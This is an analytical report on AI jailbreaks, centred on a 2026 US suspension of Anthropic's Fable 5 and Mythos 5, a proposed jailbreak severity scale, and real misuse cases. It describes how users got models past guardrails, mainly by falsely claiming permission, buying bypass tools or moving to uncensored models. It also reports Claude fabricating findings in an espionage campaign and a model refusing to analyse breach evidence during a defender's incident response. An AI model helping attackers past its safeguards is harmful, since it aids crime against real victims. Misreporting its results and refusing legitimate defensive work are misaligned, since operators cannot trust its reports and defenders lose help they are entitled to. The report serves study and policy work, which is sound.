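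There are conflicting accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and would not explain the threat.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. From then on, the company needed government approval before anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, including its own employees, could use either model. The rule applied inside the United States because export law can treat giving technology to a foreign national there as an export. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

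### How the suspension ended

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Herrera and Nolan cite press reports that officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to build those. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had publicly asked only for a fix for the reported jailbreak.

The settlement was closer to what Sacks had asked for. On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a shared method for judging future jailbreaks. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

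Claude Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it does not indicate how well the classifier would stop a new one.

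The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, examined the guardrails from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, experts within the department that had restricted the model thought well of its original guardrails. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick's public statement described several weeks of work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It did not discuss the researchers' view of the guardrails.

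### The government's case

The government's argument began with Anthropic's own warnings that Mythos-class models were too good at hacking for general release. Fable 5 was the same model behind guardrails, so only these kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered dangerous. A partner that both sides trusted had found a way past the guardrails within days.

Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that Sacks set out this position on 13 June. By this account, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and acted "reluctantly" when he refused. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious, and denied that the earlier quarrels had played any part.

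This reasoning also explains why the government left other companies' models alone. An official told Axios that those models did not reach the level of Mythos and so were not threats to national security. On this view, it matters little that a weaker model could have produced the same output, because the next bypass of Fable 5 might have released much more help than a weaker model can give.

Officials also had to decide quickly. Users would lose access for some weeks if a harmless model were suspended, while leaving a dangerous one online might allow an attack that nobody could undo. Anthropic reasons the same way when it blocks requests that are probably harmless.

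There may have been another reason for haste. Semafor reported that the White House had suspicions about a group linked to China. Fortune's summary said the group was suspected of having already used the jailbreak, while Tom's Hardware said it was suspected of having gained access to Mythos. A new classifier on Fable 5 would address only the first problem. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access to Mythos when they discussed the jailbreak. No public evidence supports either version.

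Export controls were a poor remedy for the jailbreak, however dangerous it was. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. The order also took Mythos 5 away from approved defenders, who did not need a jailbreak because Anthropic had already lifted the model's cybersecurity guardrails for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter relied on powers never designed for AI systems that the public uses over the internet. Bullock also saw a possible conflict with the First Amendment, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

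### Anthropic's case

Anthropic judged the jailbreak by what an attacker would have gained from it. It gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Some of the flaws were newly planted, so the models could not have identified all of them just by reproducing public reports. Anthropic also tested eight models on the one exploit that had been demonstrated, and all of them could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Fable 5.

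Anthropic also objected to the precedent. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that every guardrail in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so all new releases would stop if one such finding were enough to justify a recall. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI's July tests broke two rival models but not Fable 5. This supports Anthropic's argument, although Fable 5 had the additional classifier by then.

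Anthropic had said at launch that people would find jailbreaks. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped it test the guardrails for thousands of hours, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official saw the warning as an admission that Anthropic had known about the danger and released the model anyway.

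The two sides still dispute whether Anthropic refused to act. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company initially held that the issue wasn't real and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could describe the same conversation if Anthropic argued at length that the finding was minor and officials took this as a refusal.

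Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the output in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked, which was the government's worry. The best evidence on that question is the long search that found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic had also designed the guardrails with a wide safety margin, so it expected some bypasses that reached only harmless material. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself while its most valuable product was offline, and officials had no such comparison on the Friday they acted.

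Anthropic accepted government control in principle, but wanted the power to block unsafe releases to come from a law with a transparent process based on technical facts.

### Moussouris and the defensive use of flaws

Katie Moussouris heads the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic sent her Amazon's report and asked her to assess it. She writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

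She says the models repaired faulty code, and the researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the repairs. She regards this as the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, who constantly find flaws, fix them and check the fixes. To check a fix, a tester has to try to trigger the original flaw, so the test script may look much like a simple exploit.

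Moussouris therefore denied that the technique was a guardrail bypass. She argued that no developer could remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. She added that controls on US models would not affect foreign and open-weight ones, many of which she expected to catch up within months.

Moussouris's view of export controls comes from experience. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on exports of weapons and dual-use technology, added controls on "intrusion software". The wording was so broad that it also covered people who report flaws or respond to attacks. She served in the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

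Anthropic has the better argument about terminology. It had set its classifiers to block such requests and the model answered one, so this was a jailbreak, though a minor one. Later events mostly support Moussouris on the substance. Anthropic did block the technique, which she had thought it could not meaningfully do, but ordinary debugging became harder, as she had predicted. In Fable 5.1, the company chose to allow searches for flaws in source code, which is close to what Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to do.

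Her argument does not extend to a model that could find serious flaws no other tool can find, because the same defensive request would then give an attacker something new. Anthropic tries to block such searches, even though they would also help defenders. How serious such a bypass is therefore depends on what the model finds as well as on what the user asked for.

### The severity scale

During the suspension, there was no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies withdrawing a model. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for findings that are informational only, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 are for low, medium, high and critical severity.

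The level depends on four scores. Capability gain and breadth measure what an attacker gets from the jailbreak, while ease of weaponization and discoverability measure how soon it could cause real-world harm.

| Score | What it measures | Low when | High when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The output is at an expert's level or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences |
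| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works for | It works on a single flaw | It works on many different targets |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

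Capability gain depends on whether the output would help someone who already knows cybersecurity, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker must be at using language models. A jailbreak might need a very skilled prompter and still produce something that would impress a professional hacker. Capability gain also depends on the quality of the output. A technique that produces 100 supposed flaws, of which three are real, scores lower because the attacker needs an expert to pick out the real ones.

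A grader adds the four scores to get an initial level, then may raise it but never lower it. Anthropic says a grader might raise the level if, for example, one output is dangerous enough by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other open findings. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak in active use against power grids or banks, the company promises to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity.

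Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means four, a critical jailbreak is 4³ = 64 times as serious as a low one. This helps to explain why the scale adds scores that one might expect it to multiply. A technique that is twice as useful to attackers and works on twice as many targets could do about four times the harm. If each score is roughly the logarithm of the quantity it measures, adding the scores has the same effect as multiplying the quantities:

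log(gain) + log(breadth) = log(gain × breadth)

A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new does no additional harm, however broad, easy and well known it is, but simply adding the scores could still give it a high total. A separate rule therefore ends the scoring if capability gain is zero and rates the finding CJS-0.

Under this rule, Amazon's finding would be CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of the weaker models are right. The grader would never reach the other three scores, even though the technique was fairly simple. The government's main concern, that the same technique might open up more of Mythos, would not affect the result until somebody demonstrated it.

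#### Log4Shell at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used logging software Log4j. The flaw let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and used it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew about the flaw. Assuming no other tool could have found it, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe.

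Now suppose someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw in the same code. Log4Shell is public and every security scanner detects it, so the attacker could have learned of it without the model. The capability gain is zero, and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model did the same thing in both cases, but the rating differs because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

The fall to zero is reasonable here partly because an attacker who finds Log4Shell today learns something that defenders have known for years. Defenders can scan their systems for it and install the repaired version.

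### Comparison with CVSS

Security teams have long used a similar scale for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US non-profit, owns it. Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains that CVSS is meant to help response teams quickly calculate how severe a flaw is. Scores run from 0 to 10 and reflect how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow. The 9.3 for EchoLeak and the 6.5 for a later Copilot flaw were CVSS scores.

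The two scales treat time differently. Log4Shell's CVSS base score was 10 in 2021 and is still 10, because it describes what the flaw allows on a server that still has it. Users can adjust the score for current threats and their own systems, but the base score does not depend on what other tools can do. Scoring on the CJS scale starts with a comparison to other tools and can stop there.

Ordinary software flaws also behave more predictably than jailbreaks. The same input has the same effect on the same version of Log4j, so two teams can check each other's work. A jailbreak may succeed on one attempt in five and stop working after an update that its discoverer never hears about. The ease-of-weaponization score partly accounts for retries, but graders who run a few attempts each could still reach different scores by chance. If a technique works 20% of the time, a tester who tries it ten times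 has about an 11% chance of seeing no success.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS and in two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, and SSVC helps an organisation decide what to do about it. Security teams use them because a severity score alone is not enough to decide which flaw to repair first, as attackers may ignore a severe flaw and already be exploiting a moderate one. The CJS scale combines severity and likelihood, since its last two scores in effect measure how likely misuse is.

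CVSS remains useful for AI products whose flaws resemble those of other software. Intigriti considers it the right tool for many AI security findings, but thinks AI safety needs criteria specific to each customer. The Copilot leak fits CVSS well because a company can state what data an attacker could take. But when a jailbreak makes a model explain something dangerous, no system loses data, and the harm depends on what the user does next.

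In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system in the style of CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These criteria correspond closely to three of Anthropic's four scores. An industry body's proposal is more likely than one company's draft to become a common standard, which would let a government compare a jailbreak of Claude with one of Gemini.

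### Developers who grade themselves

Anthropic called the reported jailbreak minor, then drafted a scale on which it would probably score zero. The scale may still be right, but a company has obvious reasons to prefer a low score. The ban on lowering a score after the calculation offers limited protection, because a developer can choose low scores from the start. Under the zero-gain rule, whoever decides which other tools count as "widely available" may be able to end the scoring at the first step.

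Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that, in FAR.AI's experience of reporting jailbreaks, AI companies listen to findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their guardrails and don't guarantee that they will act. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak.

Software companies also score their own flaws, as Microsoft did with Copilot, but an outsider who understands a published flaw can recalculate the CVSS score. Outside checks are harder with jailbreaks, because publishing the details may give attackers a working technique. In June, most experts had to judge Amazon's finding from other people's descriptions of it.

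An outside examiner with confidential access could solve much of this problem. Anthropic has promised to give US government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their guardrails, to notify officials of significant jailbreaks, and to share its fixes for independent testing. These commitments are voluntary and cover only one company, and Anthropic's new scale does not require an outsider to confirm a score. The Frontier Model Forum's proposal could keep each company from inventing its own standard, but the Forum's members are the same companies whose models would be graded.

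A government may not be a neutral judge either. The officials who acted in June had no published standard and were already at odds with the company. A specialist body such as CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute seems better suited to judge, especially if it must explain its scores.

### A baseline that moves

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do, so a jailbreak of one model can become less severe because a competitor releases another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question. If open-weight models match the leading closed ones in cybersecurity after four to seven months, as the UK AI Security Institute found, a score could be out of date within half a year.

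A jailbreak's score can fall even when the world becomes more dangerous. In the Log4Shell example, the world became safer as defenders found and repaired the flaw. But if a competitor releases a powerful model with weak guardrails, attackers gain a new tool, and a jailbreak of Fable 5 that reaches the same ability scores lower than before.

The problem is worse when several companies share a weakness. If ten companies' models all gave the same dangerous help after a jailbreak, each company would compare its model with the other nine, find no capability gain and score its own jailbreak as zero. Each would be right that fixing its model alone would achieve little, but if all ten fixed theirs, attackers would lose that help. If a jailbroken rival counts as an available tool, this is a practical problem, because FAR.AI's results show that someone could jailbreak Grok 4.5 cheaply.

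Small steps can hide a large change in the same way. If each new model is 10% more useful to attackers than the best one already available, each jailbreak gives attackers a gain of only 10%, which doesn't look serious. But after eight releases, the models are more than twice as useful to attackers as at the start (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1).

Even so, a moving baseline is right for some decisions. A government considering whether to suspend a product needs to know how much safer people would be without it. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a suspension mostly hurts legitimate users. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2026, would be better for tracking how dangerous the whole field is becoming. Graders could report scores against both. A low score against current tools and a high one against the fixed baseline would indicate a problem that no single company can solve.

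### Many minor bypasses

Both the CJS scale and the June dispute concern one technique at a time. An attacker might instead combine several bypasses that each give too little help to alarm anyone.

Suppose an attack has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that completes each step 80% of the time would complete the whole attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). A stronger model that completes each step 95% of the time would complete it about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A grader who compares the models step by step would miss most of this difference. This is relevant to Mythos-class models because they can combine several flaws into one attack without human help.

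Anthropic partly anticipates this by letting graders raise a jailbreak's score when it links with other open findings and the combined risk is materially worse. Someone has to notice the link first, and the findings may come from different researchers in different months. The zero-gain rule could also keep a grader from ever considering the combination, if each bypass scores zero and the scoring stops there.

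The objection does not show that the government was right about Amazon's report, which contained one technique, one demonstration of an exploit and no chain of attacks. Minor bypasses often unlock only harmless material from the safety margin, and ten harmless answers usually remain harmless when combined. But a developer that files each bypass as informational and forgets it could miss the few that matter. Graders would do better to keep the zero-scoring findings on record, test them in combination and compare them with monitoring data from real accounts.

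## What bypassed models have been used for

Evidence of what people have done with bypassed models comes mostly from AI companies, which can search their own records, and from attackers who accidentally left files exposed. Most of this evidence concerns hacking, fraud and sexual images. For biological and chemical weapons, researchers depend much more on tests.

### Logs that attackers left exposed

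Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which let a model write and run software, leave a log of the user's prompts on the computer. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected logs that some attackers had accidentally exposed online. The group's *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, describes people using AI to write malicious software, run criminal operations on a larger scale and search for software flaws.

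The guardrails gave little protection. Talos found that most of the time the attacker claimed to have permission and the model complied, whichever company had made it. It found no sophisticated disguises. This counts as a jailbreak if the developer meant to block the work for people without permission. Nick Biasini of Talos had hoped for more protection, but acknowledged in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the models "are in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

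The models sometimes objected, but inconsistently. One refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, yet in other conversations the same user only had to claim to own the target. Another built a basic tool for flooding websites with traffic, then resisted improving it.

The results also varied widely:

| Activity | Outcome | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing passwords and source code | Files from 54 systems, out of a target list of 9,180 | No conversations survived, so it is unclear whether a model objected |
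| Building a tool to flood websites with traffic | A basic tool, for someone who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 Android TVs | The logs don't establish that an attack followed |
| Mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers | Up to 582 machines at once, and some payments | The surviving conversations don't connect AI to the mining software |
| Breaking into apps on the messaging service Telegram | A copied database with over 1,300 users | A model with guardrails had resisted, so the attacker switched to an uncensored one |
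| Guessing passwords | About 1.9 million attempts and no successful login | Some of the user's other work looked like legitimate security testing |

Talos concludes that how much AI could help attackers depended largely on their skill. Novices got tools that worked to some extent but that they could not improve, while experienced attackers built effective systems for breaking into networks.

These cases can't be used to calculate a success rate. Careful attackers don't leave their logs in public, so the collection overrepresents careless ones. Talos also often could not tell whether someone had a client's permission. Cisco sells security products, which gives it a commercial interest in Biasini's advice to companies not to trust the models' guardrails. But the logs record real attempts, and they suggest that many attackers haven't needed the elaborate techniques that researchers test.

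### An espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators had posed as employees of security firms doing defensive tests, another false claim of permission.

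Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the practical work, including searching stolen data for anything valuable. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as which data to take. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results.

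Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign. It closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing ways to detect largely autonomous attacks earlier.

The 80% to 90% estimate measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much harm it added. The group was well funded and mostly used openly available security tools, so it might have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude, though more slowly and with more staff. Anthropic could also see only the activity on its own service.

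Similar operations have since become more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes state services, criminal groups and individuals using AI in this way. One Russian-speaking operation targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Google has reported that state-backed groups from North Korea, Iran and China have misused its Gemini models.

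Anthropic found no cases of hacking with Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. That is encouraging, but Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of the nine months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detects.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

Some people sell bypasses. Microsoft says a network it calls Storm-2139 used stolen customer credentials to enter AI services, altered what the services would produce, and resold the access with instructions. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators who made the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users. The users mostly made sexual images, often of celebrities who had not consented.

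In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. The court let it seize a website that the network depended on. Members began speculating about who the defendants were, and some apparently emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. Others posted the lawyers' names and personal details online. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, the UK, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to protect possible criminal investigations. It was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors in several countries.

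Microsoft's *Amended Complaint* relies on laws against computer fraud, circumventing copyright protections and misusing trademarks, among others. Its claims are allegations in a civil case. Closing the stolen accounts would have stopped the network's customers for a while, but the tools for getting past the content guardrails could have worked again with new accounts.

Expert hours, the UK AI Security Institute's measure of resistance, describe the creators' work. The customers needed only to pay and follow instructions.

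### The argument that jailbreaks cause serious harm

A jailbreak adds much to the danger of weapons and cyberattacks only if the model's output is correct, the user can act on it, and the user could not easily get the same help elsewhere.

A fake sexual image can humiliate the person it depicts as soon as someone shares it, even if the image is inaccurate and its maker has no skill. The first and third premises therefore matter much less for Storm-2139's customers than for someone trying to make a weapon.

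#### Whether the output is correct

A bypassed model may give worse answers than usual, for instance because it has to decode a disguised request while working on the problem. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measures this loss as a share of the model's original performance:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%. A high tax would give some protection even after a guardrail failed.

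Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found, in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), that this protection shrinks as models improve. They tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. On average, the small model Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, using its maximum amount of reasoning, lost 7.7%. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under the attack that best evaded Anthropic's classifiers. Stronger models understood disguised requests better, so they had less trouble answering them correctly.

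However, multiple-choice questions are easier than most of what an attacker would need a model to do. The average loss across the models was 12.0% on the questions requiring the least reasoning and 21.8% on those requiring the most. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, some of the jailbreaks reduced Opus 4.6's performance by an average of 40%. The first premise is therefore sound for factual questions put to a strong model, but less certain for long projects.

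A model's errors also hinder some attackers more than others. The spies who used Claude could quickly check whether a stolen password worked, but a person following a faulty laboratory procedure may discover the mistake only after days of work, and may not know which step caused it.

There is less public evidence on chemical weapons. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly supported efforts to develop such weapons "in small ways" when Anthropic tested them in certain settings where the model operates a computer. This is evidence that the models would help, but the help may have been wrong or too small to make a difference.

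#### Whether the user could get the help elsewhere

The alternatives to a bypassed model include the internet, textbooks, colleagues and other AI models. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic argued that weaker models could produce everything in Amazon's report, which would mean that the jailbreak gave no advantage over those models.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a biology case in which the company's classifier blocked a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. The platform's developers later routed biology requests to more permissive models, so the scientists had an alternative.

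In another case, a researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on bird flu in mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models kept the researcher on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these gave limited, mostly clerical help, much less than a stronger model would have.

Anthropic does not claim that these scientists meant any harm, and the same work could lead to vaccines. The cases still suggest that free alternatives are not as good as Anthropic's models, because the users hid their location, created false identities and came back within days when Anthropic closed their accounts. For cybercriminals, cost may be a simpler explanation, since a stolen company account provides a strong model at someone else's expense.

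#### Whether the user can act on it

The best test of this premise in biology found little effect on beginners. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modelling the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial approximates what someone might gain by bypassing those classifiers.

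Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In a later analysis of all the tasks, people with AI were an estimated 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

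Part of the problem was that the models often recommended incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Laboratory work also requires manual skill that is hard to learn from text. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 turned beginners into competent virologists, but too few people finished to rule out a moderate effect. Anthropic had strengthened its guardrails with Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons, and the trial does not fully settle that doubt. Trained biologists might gain more than beginners, because they can carry out the procedures and are more likely to notice a wrong answer.

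A model can carry out much of a hack itself. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies by leaving the work to AI agents. The beginner also left obvious holes in the operation, much as the novices in the Talos logs produced tools that they could not repair. *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* (Larsen, 2026) reports a more sophisticated case, in which Google's researchers identified a criminal group exploiting a previously unknown flaw. The researchers believe AI helped to develop the exploit.

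Biology could move in the same direction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that agents combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that testing each separately would miss. A user needs less knowledge when an agent can operate the design software, though someone still has to do the physical work.

The argument is therefore strongest for hacking, where all three premises often hold at least in part and there are real victims. In biology, the first premise is becoming easier to defend, but the third remains doubtful for beginners. The higher stakes in biology may still justify stricter guardrails.

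### Whether open-weight models make guardrails pointless

Attackers can run open-weight models with the refusals removed, so critics argue that guardrails on closed models mainly obstruct honest users. The Telegram attacker wasted a lot of time trying to get past a closed model's refusals, then switched to an uncensored model and got results quickly.

Honest users can't always switch so easily. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* reports that in July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was dealing with a breach when its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence. The refusal delayed the company's response. Talos calls such delays a "safety penalty" that falls on defenders but not attackers.

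The objection holds for abilities that open-weight models already have, but not during the months when closed models are ahead. The bird flu case suggests that someone pushed onto a weaker model can also get less help, although the weaker models in that case were Anthropic's own.

The attackers in the Talos logs mostly used closed models, even though they could have downloaded open ones. This supports the case for guardrails less than it seems to. Talos collected the logs from programs that usually run closed models, so it was likely to find users of those models. Attackers also had little reason to switch to open models when claiming to have permission was enough to get a closed model to comply.

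Another advantage of closed services is that the company can see what its users do. Anthropic could warn the targets of the 2025 espionage campaign because the spies had used its service. Had they run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company would have had those records. Monitoring can conflict with strict refusals, though, because if a refusal sends an attacker to a private model, the company can no longer see the attack. Blocking a request makes sense when the help is dangerous and hard to find elsewhere, but when open-weight models offer the same help, answering and watching the account may protect people better.

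### The Grok images

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, to make sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom investigates X's Grok as scrutiny of deepfakes and nudification tools increases* (2026) reports that researchers cited by Bloomberg estimated users were generating up to 6,700 images of undressed people an hour. According to Computer Weekly, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December and found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

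The law firm Taylor Wessing quotes a public defence of Grok, according to which it refuses to produce anything illegal and "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" may sometimes cause something unexpected. That would mean users had jailbroken a guarded system. But the firm writes that Grok's image tool, unlike OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo, appears to have had no safeguards against intimate or nudified images, and that the surge in such images reportedly followed the introduction of a "spicy mode" for images and video.

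The number of images doesn't show whether users bypassed a guardrail or none existed. Ordinary requests could have produced thousands an hour if they worked, but so could requests that bypassed a guardrail as weak as those in the Talos logs. The spicy mode is stronger evidence, because a company that adds a feature for sexual content has chosen to permit at least some of it. The evidence therefore suggests that there was no guardrail against undressed images of adults. A user who asked for such an image and received it had not jailbroken the model, however harmful the image was.

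Images of children are harder to classify as jailbreaks. If Grok had a guardrail against illegal content, every such image was a failure of that guardrail, and a user who deliberately obtained one had jailbroken the system. If such content was prohibited only in principle or in the terms of use, no guardrail failed, since neither can stop a model from producing an image. *Elon Musk's X under fire from Ofcom over complaints* (Parkin, 2026) quotes a statement from Grok that it had "identified lapses in safeguards", which implies that some existed. But a chatbot's account of its own design is poor evidence, because it can generate a plausible explanation without access to the facts.

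In mid-January, X announced measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. From then on, getting such an edit past the measures would be a jailbreak. The measures reportedly did not apply to the separate Grok Assistant on X, so an image made there would show a gap in coverage rather than a jailbreak. On the morning of 15 January, users in the UK, France and Belgium could reportedly still generate images of real people in swimwear.

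Who has to act depends on whether a guardrail was bypassed or missing. Storm-2139's customers wanted similar images, but Microsoft had guardrails and could sue the people who made tools to defeat them. X also began with the users. *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* (Cress and McMahon, 2026) reports that the company answered the BBC's questions by pointing to a statement aimed at people who prompt Grok for such content. Punishing those people may be justified, but Grok would still have lacked the guardrail.

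The UK's online safety regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened an investigation on 12 January into whether X had met its legal duties to protect people from illegal content. Those duties could apply whether a guardrail had failed or had never existed. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom welcomed the new measures but kept the investigation open. On 3 February, it set out its next steps and explained that the Online Safety Act, the law it was enforcing, is limited in how it applies to AI chatbots.

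## Secret prompts, confidential documents and copied models

A bypass can also harm the company that offers the model by giving a competitor the system prompt, confidential documents the model can read, or the model's capabilities, which can cost billions of dollars to develop. Zhou and colleagues observe that developers increasingly treat system prompts, tool definitions and application logic as intellectual property. The most relevant law is trade-secret law, which protects information only while it stays secret.

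### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means, and if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner can sue anyone who acquires the secret knowing, or having reason to know, that it was obtained by improper means, which include theft, bribery and misrepresentation. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that reverse engineering, which means studying a product to work out how it was made, is a proper means. For example, a rival may buy a soft drink, analyse it in a laboratory and sell a copy.

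| What the company wants to protect | Value from secrecy | Reasonable measures | Improper means |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Disputed; it may be a short set of instructions for someone else's model | Confidentiality agreements; few staff with access; training the model not to reveal it | Disputed if the user only typed questions; clearer if the user lied about who they were |
| Documents the model can read | Often clear, as with customer lists and prices | Letting the model read only what its current user may see | Clear if an outsider takes them from an employee's assistant; doubtful if the chatbot tells anyone who asks |
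| The model's skill | Very high | Keeping the weights private; contract terms; identity checks; watching for mass collection | Disputed, because the company sells the answers from which a rival learns |

### Documents the model can read

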